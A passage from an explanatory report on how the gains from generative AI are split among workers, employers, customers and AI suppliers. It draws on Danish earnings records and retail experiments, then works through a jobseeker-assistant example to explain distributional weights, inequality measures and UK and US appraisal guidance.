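In the last row of the agency's table, translators get an extra £1 an hour for 15 hours, or £15. The customer gets £40, the owner £20 and the supplier £25, bringing the total to £100.

Each of these figures needs a comparison with similar agencies that don't use AI. A price cut counts in full only if the translation is as good as before. If £10 of the supplier's £25 in revenue pays for computing, the supplier gains £15.

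Sometimes the four measured shares add up to less than the reported saving. The staff may have overestimated the time they saved, or they may be working at an easier pace, which benefits them but doesn't appear in payroll records.

### Pay in the Danish records

The best evidence on the workers' share comes from the Danish records that Humlum and Vestergaard linked to their survey of 11 exposed occupations. An earlier version of their study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), reported that users saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours, and estimated that 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains reached their earnings. For someone on £30,000 a year, 2.8% of working time is worth £840, of which £25 to £59 would reach their pay.

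That range is less certain than it looks. The records, which then ran to June 2024, ruled out an average earnings effect above 1%. A 1% effect would be over a third of the time saved, so the records alone can't show that the share was as low as 7%.

The March 2026 version follows earnings to December 2024 and again finds no effect of chatbot use on earnings or hours, this time ruling out average effects above 2%. For a saving of 2.8%, that limit is not very informative. The results for the heaviest users are more informative, because Humlum and Vestergaard found no detectable rise in earnings even among people who said they saved more than an hour on each day they used a chatbot. When asked directly, 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

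A simple comparison of pay would have given a very different answer. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users, and other users earned about 4% more, but both groups already earned more before ChatGPT existed.

Most users (85%) spent at least some of the time they saved on other work tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Employers therefore seem to have received extra work for the same pay. The firms' financial records were available only up to 2022, so it is unknown whether that work led to profit, lower prices or nothing of value. For teachers, one of the 11 occupations, much of any gain would go to pupils or taxpayers.

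Fixed pay scales alone don't explain the result, because software developers and marketers, who can negotiate individually, gained no more than teachers, whose pay is set centrally. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some workers may accept unchanged pay because chatbots make their work easier or more interesting, or that workers may overestimate how much the tools help.

The comparison would also miss any change in pay that users and non-users shared. Humlum and Vestergaard think such changes were small, partly because 99.5% of non-users reported no effect on their earnings either.

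Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who changed occupation than for other employed Danes. Only about 3 of those points came from moving into occupations that pay more on average. But people often change occupation for better pay, and most of the comparison group stayed in the same occupation. Comparing chatbot users who switched with non-users who switched would show how much of the 12 points is related to AI.

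### Sales and shoppers on a retail platform

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied customers. Between September 2023 and June 2024, a large cross-border online retailer ran seven randomised experiments with generative AI. Prices were the same with and without AI. The researchers had detailed sales data for five of the experiments. In four of those, they could compare shoppers who had spent less than the median in the previous 30 days with those who had spent more.

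| Use of AI | What it replaced | Effect on sales | Shoppers who had spent less | Shoppers who had spent more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot for questions before buying | A message that no help was available | +16.3% | +27.8% | +6.8% |
| Interpreting searches | Basic translation | +2.9% | +7.5% | −0.6% |
| Product descriptions | Human descriptions or none | +2.1% | +5.6% | 0.0% |
| Marketing messages | Human messages | +1.6% (not significant) | +20.6% | −5.9% |
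| Titles of Google adverts | Sellers' titles | −4.5% (not significant) | | |

The 16.3% gain in sales comes mostly from having any help at all, since sales did not differ significantly when the retailer compared the chatbot with human agents instead.

In all four experiments, AI significantly raised sales to the shoppers who had spent less, but had no significant effect on sales to the others. Fang and colleagues suggest that inexperienced shoppers have more trouble finding and judging products. Higher spending doesn't prove that these shoppers benefited, since the AI text may simply have been more persuasive. They did not return more goods or give lower ratings, and returns fell by 3.9% with the AI descriptions and 11.4% with the AI messages. That is reassuring, but some shoppers may have kept cheap items they disliked because posting them back to another country was too much trouble.

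The evidence on sellers is weaker. Better search seemed to help newer and smaller sellers more than others, but those differences were significant only at the 10% level, and the other experiments that could compare sellers showed almost no difference. The chatbot and the product descriptions covered only goods that the retailer sold itself, so the retailer received those extra sales directly.

Fang and colleagues estimate that four of the uses together add about $5 a year in sales per consumer. More than half of that comes from better search. The retailer tested search for nine days each in Arabic, Japanese and Polish. It chose these languages because its old translation had worked poorly for them, so the effect in other languages may be smaller.

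The $5 is also spending, so it has to be divided further. Suppose a shopper values the extra goods at $7, and they cost $4 to make and deliver. The shopper gains $2, and the seller, the retailer and whoever supplies the AI share the remaining $1. The experiments don't show how they split it.

One of the other two experiments shows how a gain can be purely a transfer. When shoppers asked their bank to reverse a payment, an AI agent argued the seller's case. It raised sellers' success rate by 15%, according to the retailer's own analysis. Each extra win for a seller is a refund that a shopper doesn't get, which is an improvement only if the shopper's claim was unjustified.

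### Sales that other shops lose

A shopper who buys trainers from this retailer because its chatbot answered a question might otherwise have bought them from another shop. If $4 of the extra $5 would have gone to other shops, those shops lose $4 in sales and total retail sales rise by only $1. The shopper may still benefit from finding a better pair, but the retailer's sales figures greatly overstate the gain to the economy.

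Fang and colleagues checked whether shoppers bought less of other things from the same retailer, and found no significant change. They had no data on purchases from rivals, and couldn't check whether people had merely bought sooner. Bank-card records for the shoppers in each experiment would show both. A retailer could also turn the chatbot on only in randomly chosen countries and check whether rivals' sales fall there.

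### Labour's share of national income

National statistics avoid this problem, because a sale that moves from one shop to another leaves the total unchanged. The usual measure is the labour share, the part of a country's income that employers pay out in wages and benefits. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the United States, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

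The remaining 50.4% includes profit, rent, some taxes, the income of self-employed people and depreciation, the value equipment loses as it wears out. If companies buy more computer chips that last only a few years, depreciation rises and the labour share falls, even if owners are no richer.

Workers can also be better off while their share of income falls. If a country's income grows from £100 to £110 and total pay rises from £50 to £53, the labour share drops from 50% to 48%.

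The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports that a different official measure, which covers businesses outside farming, is also at a record low. The two percentages have different bases, so the difference between 52.8% and 49.6% isn't a fall over one quarter.

This second series goes back far enough to show that the decline began long before generative AI. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts workers' share at 63.9% in early 2000. It has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), so most of the drop came before ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001 (EconoTimes, 2026, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*). *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil,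 2026) lists globalisation, weaker unions and automation in general among the causes.

The Danish figures allow a rough estimate of how much chatbots could have lowered the labour share by late 2024. The 11 exposed occupations account for about 20% of hours and earnings in Denmark. If everyone in them saved 2.8% of their hours, and employers kept the entire saving by paying for less work, the labour share in an economy where workers receive 50% of income would fall by 50 × 0.20 × 0.028, or about 0.3 percentage points. AI systems have improved a great deal since then and the effect may now be larger, but its size can't be determined from the labour share.

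### Income by fifth of households

The labour share also combines the pay of chief executives and cleaners. But official figures on household income separate rich from poor, and Equitable Growth (2026), a US research and grant-making organisation, reports them for 2025, adjusted for inflation.

| Households | Growth in income, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Poorest fifth | 1.5% |
| Middle three fifths together | 2.7% |
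| Richest fifth | 2.0% |
| All | 2.1% |

The poorest households fell behind, but the incomes of the richest also grew more slowly than those of households in the middle. This doesn't fit a simple account in which AI's gains were already going to the richest. However, this measure of income excludes rises in share prices, which have made many owners of AI companies richer.

Neither set of figures can yet be attributed to AI. Interest rates, trade, taxes and benefits all changed over the same period, and the figures don't show which employers or households use AI. A better test would compare how the labour share changed in firms that adopted AI early and in similar firms that adopted it late, though this would miss any effects the early adopters had on the late ones.

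### Whether owners will gain most

Leigh argues that AI could narrow the gaps between workers and still make society more unequal. When AI takes over a task, the income from that task moves from the person who did it to whoever owns the system. He cites a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth. Because returns compound, £100,000 grows over 20 years to about £219,000 at 4% a year and £321,000 at 6%, while a household with no savings gains nothing from the higher rate.

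Leigh also notes that factories bought their own electrical machinery, whereas most businesses rent AI from a handful of companies. If every bank and retailer depends on the same few models, the models' owners could become "toll roads". The agency's equivalent is its single supplier, which charges nearly £100 per manual.

The record-low labour share fits this argument, as does the $400.9 billion rise in US corporate profits that Crosby reports for the second quarter of 2026. But neither figure separates AI's effect from other causes. Moll and colleagues' model shows what would follow if automation raised returns on wealth, but it doesn't measure whether AI has done so.

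The opposing argument is that competition will pass the gain on to customers. A retailer's chatbot wins sales from rivals only while the rivals don't have one. Fang and colleagues say industry-wide adoption might cancel out these gains by making competition tougher. Retailers would then have higher costs and no extra sales, while shoppers would keep the better service. Competition among AI suppliers would also hold down their fees, and Egan and colleagues found in card records that consumers often switch suppliers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' comparison of consumer surplus with AI companies' revenue also supports the argument, but it leaves out the companies' costs.

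This case has its own gap, because none of these studies measured a fall in prices. The retail experiments held prices fixed. The card records cover people with personal subscriptions, who can switch providers in minutes, while a bank that has built its help desk around one company's model may need months.

The two arguments imply different profit margins. If competition passes the gain to customers, firms that adopt AI early should earn more at first, then lose the advantage as rivals catch up and prices fall. If Leigh is right, margins should stay high, particularly at the AI suppliers. It is too early to tell in late 2026, because many firms are still adopting AI and some suppliers may be charging less than their systems cost to run.

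### The data that would settle the split

| Data | Who holds them | What they would show | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payroll records | Employers, tax authorities, payroll companies | Pay and hours of the same people before and after adoption | Rarely show who uses AI |
| Prices | Sellers, statistics offices | Whether customers pay less for the same thing | Quality changes too, especially in services |
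| Company accounts | Firms, tax authorities, public registers | Whether profit rose after adoption | Often appear late and seldom list AI separately |
| Supplier contracts | AI companies and their business customers | Fees, discounts and what happens to the price on renewal | Usually confidential |

Denmark comes closest to having all the data needed to trace the gain. Its statistics office already holds pay records and firms' finances, and can link both to Humlum and Vestergaard's survey. Once the accounts for 2023 onwards are available, researchers could check whether profits grew faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. They would still need price data to see whether customers received part of the gain.

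Supplier contracts are the hardest records to get, and researchers may need a competition authority to demand them. If an agency's pay, prices and profit haven't changed, researchers can't tell without the contract whether AI saved the agency nothing or saved it £100 a manual, all of which it paid to the supplier.

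## Adding up benefits across groups

By this stage an evaluator may know how many people in each group use an AI system, how much they gain, what other people lose, and how wages and prices have divided the money. A public body deciding whether to keep paying for the system still has to combine those figures. Either the richer or the poorer group can look like the main winner, depending on how the evaluator adds them up.

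### A table of gains and losses

Suppose a public employment service offers an AI job-application assistant to 100,000 jobseekers, 40,000 with degrees and 60,000 without. Uptake is 60% among graduates and 25% among non-graduates. Using the assistant raises a graduate's chance of finding a job by 4 percentage points and a non-graduate's by 8. An experiment that varied the share of users from town to town has shown that non-users lose four jobs for every ten that users gain. All non-users are equally likely to lose out, whatever their education.

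| | Graduates | Non-graduates | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobseekers | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Users | 24,000 | 15,000 | 39,000 |
| Non-users | 16,000 | 45,000 | 61,000 |
| Jobs gained by users | 960 | 1,200 | 2,160 |
| Jobs lost by non-users | 227 | 637 | 864 |
| Net gain in jobs | 733 | 563 | 1,296 |
| Net gain per 100 people | 1.83 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

Non-graduates gain twice as much from using the assistant, but so few of them use it that the group gains fewer jobs per 100 people even before displacement (2.0, against 2.4 for graduates). Displacement then widens the gap, because non-users lose 1.42 jobs per 100 and about three-quarters of non-users are non-graduates. The formula for benefit per head gives non-graduates (0.25 × 8) − (0.75 × 1.42), or about 0.94.

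That average combines 15,000 people whose chances rose by 8 points with 45,000 whose chances fell by 1.4 points, so the table needs separate rows for users and non-users. Those rows also help the employment service decide what to change. If it raised non-graduates' uptake to 60%, and the assistant helped the new users as much as the existing ones, non-graduates would gain a net 3.26 jobs per 100. The graduates' net gain would fall to 0.86, because graduates who don't use the assistant would face more competition.

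A complete table would also include employers, who may fill vacancies sooner, the assistant's supplier, and the taxpayers who fund it.

### From jobs to money

To compare the jobs with the cost of the assistant, the evaluator has to put a monetary value on them. Suppose a job is worth £6,000 over the following year to a graduate and £4,500 to a non-graduate, after tax, lost benefits and the cost of getting to work. The net gains are then worth £4.40 million to graduates, or £110 per jobseeker, and £2.53 million to non-graduates, or £42 per jobseeker. Non-graduates make up 60% of the jobseekers but get 37% of the total value.

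The total is £6.93 million. If the employment service pays the supplier £5 million, the assistant seems worth having. Any profit the supplier makes from that £5 million is a gain to its owners and belongs in the table too.

### Measures of inequality

Some evaluators also want a single number for how unequal the result is. Robinson and colleagues list the Gini coefficient, the Atkinson index and the concentration index as standard measures.

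The **Gini coefficient** usually measures income inequality. It is the average difference in income between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income. If two people earn £10,000 and £40,000, two random picks (which can be the same person) differ by £15,000 on average. The average income is £25,000, so the Gini coefficient is 15,000 / 50,000 = 0.3. It would be zero if they earned the same.

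The **Atkinson index** is the share of total income that people could give up without losing any total wellbeing if they divided the rest equally. It depends on how quickly the benefit of an extra pound falls as income rises. If someone with twice the income benefits half as much from an extra pound, two people with £10,000 and £40,000 have the same total wellbeing as they would with £20,000 each. They could therefore give up £10,000 of their £50,000, so the index is 0.2.

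Neither measure is much use for judging the assistant. A gain averaging £69 per person is too small to show up in a country's income figures. Both can also improve when nobody has gained. If the income of the person on £40,000 drops to £35,000, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.30 to 0.28.

The **concentration index** is more useful here because it describes who gets the benefit. The evaluator ranks people from poorest to richest and compares their share of the population with their share of the gain. With only two groups, and assuming graduates are the richer one, this simplifies to

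**Concentration index = poorer group's share of people − poorer group's share of the benefit**

Zero means the groups benefit in proportion to their size, and a positive number means the richer group gets more than its share. For the assistant, the index is 0.60 − 0.56 = 0.04 for the jobs that users gain, 0.17 for net jobs and 0.23 for money. It rises because displacement and the lower value of non-graduates' jobs both favour graduates. But the index would be the same if every gain were a hundred times as large, so it can't replace the table.

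### Distributional weights

A plain total in pounds ignores the fact that money means more to people who have less. A distributional weight adjusts for this:

**Weight = (group income / median income)^(−ε)**

The evaluator multiplies each group's gain or loss by its weight before adding them up. People on the median income have a weight of 1, poorer people more and richer people less. The exponent ε (epsilon) is roughly the percentage by which an extra pound loses value when income rises by 1%. Doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra pound to them if ε is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if ε is 2.

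Economists have estimated ε from decisions about insurance and saving. *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland, 2025) gives a range of 1.2 to 2.0, with a midpoint of 1.6.

| Income compared with the median | Weight if ε = 1.2 | Weight if ε = 1.6 | Weight if ε = 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter | 5.3 | 9.2 | 16 |
| Half | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
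| Double | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Four times | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

At very low incomes, the weights become so large that a small group could determine the overall result. Acland therefore uses no weight above 5 or below 0.2. If ε is 1.6, those limits affect people with less than about 37% of the median income or more than 2.7 times the median. He admits that the limits are arbitrary, but says economists know little about the value of an extra dollar at such incomes. He adds that analysts mainly need to agree on limits so that others can compare their results.

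Calculating weights from the formula is safer than copying published examples. Acland uses an ε of 1.6 and gives approximate weights of 2.5 for a US household on $40,000 and 0.5 for one on $138,000. Under the formula, these weights imply different median incomes, about $71,000 for the first and $89,000 for the second. With a median of $80,000, the formula gives weights of 3.0 and 0.42.

Suppose the graduates in the example have incomes of 1.25 times the median and the non-graduates 0.75 times. With an ε of 1.3, the value the UK government uses, the weight is 1.25^(−1.3) = 0.748 for graduates and 0.75^(−1.3) = 1.454 for non-graduates.

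| | Graduates | Non-graduates | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Net gain | £4.40m | £2.53m | £6.93m |
| Weight | 0.748 | 1.454 | |
| Weighted gain | £3.29m | £3.68m | £6.97m |
| Share of weighted gain | 47% | 53% | |

Weighting raises the non-graduates' share from 37% to 53%. But they make up 60% of the jobseekers, so the average graduate still gains more (£82, compared with £61 for the average non-graduate). These amounts are in weighted pounds, each of which represents the wellbeing that a person on the median income would get from one extra pound.

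### Mistakes in applying weights

Because the weights rise steeply at low incomes, a weight based on a group's average income is too low when incomes within the group vary. If half the non-graduates had half the median income and the other half had the median, their average income would still be 0.75 times the median, which gives a weight of 1.45. But the weights for the two halves would be 2.46 and 1, which average 1.73.

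With data on individuals, an evaluator can give each person a separate weight. If only income bands are available, Acland suggests averaging the weights at the two ends of the band, then averaging the result with the weight at the middle. For a band from half the median to the median, that gives (1.73 + 1.45) / 2 = 1.59. If people's incomes are spread evenly across the band, the exact average weight is 1.54.

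Income should also mean what a household can spend, after taxes and benefits and adjusted for its size. Analysts who use wages instead can badly misjudge who is poor. Acland expected a high weight for teachers in Head Start, a US early-education programme for poor families, because the teachers' pay is low. But he calculated a weight of only 0.713, because many of them live with someone who earns much more. The same might be true of call-centre staff or teaching assistants who use an AI system.

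Costs need weights too. In the Head Start case, taxpayers would have paid $1.89 billion for a proposed rule worth $1.18 billion to teachers. Acland reports that the rule breaks even after weighting. But with the weights he gives, including 0.509 for taxpayers, the cost of $0.96 billion still exceeds the benefit of $0.84 billion.

A group can have different weights for its costs and benefits. Acland studied a proposed rule on testing talc cosmetics for asbestos and found that the consumers who would benefit most had higher incomes than those who would pay most. The weight was 1.397 for consumers' benefits and 1.957 for their costs, so a benefit of $10 million would become $14.0 million, and a cost of $9 million would become $17.6 million. Something similar could happen if a company raised all its customers' bills to pay for a chatbot that mainly its richer customers used.

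An evaluator can also accidentally adjust for income twice. Suppose a chatbot saves an hour for a lawyer who would pay £60 for it and an hour for a cleaner who would pay £8. Valuing both hours at £20 already counts the cleaner's hour at more than she would pay and the lawyer's at less, so applying income weights to the £20 would adjust for income again.

### Official guidance in the US and the UK

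In November 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave federal agencies the option of using distributional weights, with an ε of 1.4. The option appeared in two guidance documents, Circular A-4 for regulations and Circular A-94 for government programmes more generally.

Both versions lasted less than 18 months. On 31 January 2025, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered OMB to revoke the new Circular A-4 and bring back the 2003 version, which does not endorse weighting. That April, OMB's director restored the 1992 version of Circular A-94 (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Developers, charities and state governments in the US can still use weights in their own evaluations, but they no longer have a federal standard to follow.

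The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guidance on judging proposals for public spending, still lets analysts apply weights, but doesn't require them. The formula is the same, with an ε of 1.3 based on a review of international evidence, and it uses household incomes adjusted for household size. Analysts who apply weights must show the weighted and unweighted figures together. The effort put into the analysis should match the size of the effects. If few effects differ between groups, a description is enough. If redistribution is an aim of the proposal, or the effects on different groups are highly significant, the analysis should estimate how each group's welfare would change.

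The *Green Book* is mainly for deciding whether to go ahead with a proposal, and separate guidance covers evaluation afterwards. An evaluator can use the same formula for both, which makes it easier to compare what an AI system achieved with what its backers expected. The *Green Book* counts only value to UK residents, and this rule is less suitable for AI. If a contractor's staff in Manila lose their jobs because of a British company's chatbot, the official total leaves out their loss, so an evaluator who wants to count it needs a separate row.

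### Whose weights they are

Opponents of the 2023 US guidance objected that the weights reflected the views of the officials who chose them rather than society's. With an ε of 1.4 and a median income of $75,000, a dollar of benefit to a household on $400,000 counts as less than ten cents. Neither Congress nor the voters had agreed to such weights, and US taxes redistribute far less than the weights would imply. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter against the proposal.

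Opponents also argue that weights can justify wasteful ways of helping poorer people. Suppose a scheme gives non-graduates a benefit of £1 for every £1.40 it costs taxpayers on the median income. The scheme passes a weighted test because the £1 counts as £1.45, but the non-graduates would be better off with the £1.40 in cash. This is a good reason to compare an AI system with other ways of helping the same people. It is a weaker argument against weights themselves, because an employment service may have no power to hand out cash, and raising taxes to fund cash payments has its own costs.

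Supporters of weighting reply that adding up money without explicit weights still gives richer people more weight. Sunstein (2013), in *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare*, gives the example of a rich man with a good television who would pay $1,000 for a new one, although he would gain little from it. A poor man with no television would greatly enjoy one but would pay only $75. Adding up what they would pay counts the rich man's small gain about 13 times as much as the poor man's larger one. Fleurbaey and Hammitt, in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?*, write that unweighted analysis has a widely recognised bias towards the wealthy.

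In the jobseeker example, if ε is 1.3, a graduate needs about 1.9 times as much money as a non-graduate to get the same increase in wellbeing. An unweighted total therefore gives a graduate's gain in wellbeing about 1.9 times the weight of an equal gain for a non-graduate.

This reply shows that leaving out the weights isn't neutral, but not which weights are right. Hammitt (2026) argues in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that data can't settle which are right, because every method of estimating ε relies on a strong assumption.

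Estimates of how quickly extra money loses value often come from people's attitudes to risk. Suppose someone would swap an even chance of winning £1,000 or nothing for a certain £250. The first £250 may add half as much to her wellbeing as the full £1,000 would, which would mean that extra pounds lose value quickly. Or every pound may add the same amount, and she may dislike risk. She would make the same choice in either case. Some philosophers and economists think choices about risk measure wellbeing, but they have to assume that people are neutral towards risks to their wellbeing.

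Other methods have similar gaps. Researchers can compare the life satisfaction of people with different incomes, but only if a rise from 4 to 5 is the same gain in wellbeing as a rise from 7 to 8, and is the same for everyone. They can infer ε from a country's tax rates, but governments setting those rates also consider whether people will work less. Hammitt concludes that choosing the weights requires judgement. He adds that the weights could depend on more than income. He expects older people to have smaller weights than younger people with the same income, partly because they have fewer years left to spend the money.

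Surveys of the public also give different answers depending on the question. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) reviews studies of how much people dislike income inequality. When researchers ask about taking money from a richer person and giving some of it to a poorer one, the answers usually imply an exponent of 0.1 to 0.5. When they ask people to choose between an equal society and a richer but less equal one, the answers imply anything from 1 to more than 3. In the jobseeker example, exponents from the first kind of question would give non-graduates 38% to 43% of the weighted total, while exponents of 1 to 3 would give them 49% to 73%.

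In their own survey of 2,068 UK adults, Layard and Oparina asked about wellbeing instead of money. They set the importance of raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 3 out of 10 at 100, and asked respondents to rate a rise from 9 to 10 on the same scale. The median answer was 49. If poorer people are also less satisfied with their lives, this suggests a second reason to give them more weight. The first is that a pound may add more to their wellbeing, which is what ε measures. The second is that people may think the same gain in wellbeing matters more for someone who has less of it. But about a fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all, and their answers showed no preference for helping the least satisfied. Those who understood the questions showed a stronger preference than the median suggests.

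Both sides are partly right, because every total uses weights and nobody has shown that any one set represents society's values. A weighted total is therefore best read as conditional. If an extra pound loses value at the assumed rate, non-graduates get 53% of the benefit.

### Changing the assumptions

Since ε is a matter of judgement and displacement is hard to measure, the evaluator should check how far the result depends on each.

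| Jobs lost by non-users, per 100 that users gain | Net jobs per 100 graduates | Net jobs per 100 non-graduates | Non-graduates' share of money | Weighted share, ε = 1.2 | Weighted share, ε = 1.3 | Weighted share, ε = 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.40 | 2.00 | 48% | 63% | 65% | 72% |
| 20 | 2.12 | 1.47 | 44% | 59% | 60% | 68% |
| 40 | 1.83 | 0.94 | 37% | 52% | 53% | 62% |
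| 60 | 1.55 | 0.41 | 23% | 35% | 36% | 45% |

With displacement at 40%, varying ε across Acland's whole range changes the non-graduates' weighted share by ten percentage points, from 52% to 62%. With ε at 1.3, raising displacement from 20% to 60% cuts their share by 24 points. The employment service would therefore learn more by measuring displacement more accurately than by debating ε.

The UK government recommends calculating "switching values", the points at which a conclusion changes. Non-graduates as a group start to lose jobs when displacement passes about 75%. At 100%, the assistant creates no extra jobs and moves 393 jobs from non-graduates to graduates. The unweighted total still shows a gain of £0.59 million, because each of those jobs is worth £1,500 more to a graduate than to a non-graduate. The weighted total, with an ε of 1.3, turns negative once displacement passes about 94%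 and shows a loss of £0.81 million at 100%.

The result also depends on who loses the jobs. The example assumes that graduates and non-graduates compete for the same vacancies. If they applied for entirely different ones, users in each group would take jobs only from non-users in the same group. At 40% displacement, the net gains would then be 1.44 jobs per 100 graduates and 1.20 per 100 non-graduates, and the non-graduates' share of the money would be 48% instead of 37%. Evaluators should therefore record both the number of people who lose out and their education.

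The estimated effects on users are uncertain too. Suppose the 8-point effect on non-graduates has a confidence interval from 4 to 12 points. Their net gain could then range from 0.23 to 1.64 jobs per 100. Even the top of that range is slightly below the graduates' 1.68, so the finding that graduates gain more per head depends mostly on uptake, not on the exact size of the effect.

### Which figures to publish

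Supporters and critics of the assistant can both quote true figures. The supplier could advertise that the assistant helps non-graduates twice as much as graduates, while a critic could point out that graduates get almost twice as many extra jobs per head.

| Figure | Graduates | Non-graduates | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect on users | +4 points | +8 points | Who gains more by using the assistant? |
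| Jobs gained by users, per 100 people in the group | 2.40 | 2.00 | Who gains more from the offer, ignoring losses to non-users? |
| Net jobs per 100 people in the group | 1.83 | 0.94 | Which group has more extra people in work, for its size? |
| Share of the money | 63% | 37% | Who gets the money? |
| Share of the weighted total (ε = 1.3) | 47% | 53% | Who gets the extra wellbeing, if ε is 1.3? |

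The report should always include the plain table of gains and losses, with each group's size and uptake, the effects on users and non-users, and a range for each estimate. Readers can calculate everything else from it once they have the value of a job and each group's income. Readers given only a weighted total or a concentration index couldn't work out that 45,000 non-graduates who never used the assistant were worse off.

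If the evaluator converts the gains into money, they should also report the unweighted total, because a budget holder needs it to compare the gains with the cost. A weighted total is worth reporting when the groups' incomes differ a lot. It should appear beside the unweighted one, as the *Green Book* requires, with the value of ε, the incomes used, any limits on the weights, and the results for at least one lower and one higher ε. The evaluator should choose ε, the groups and the comparison before seeing any results.

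A shared format would help readers compare one AI system with another. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) proposes that US agencies work with the National Science Foundation to produce model analyses for different types of regulation. Public bodies that buy AI systems could produce similar analyses for AI tutors, benefit-claims chatbots and job-application assistants, starting with an agreed list of groups and a standard table.
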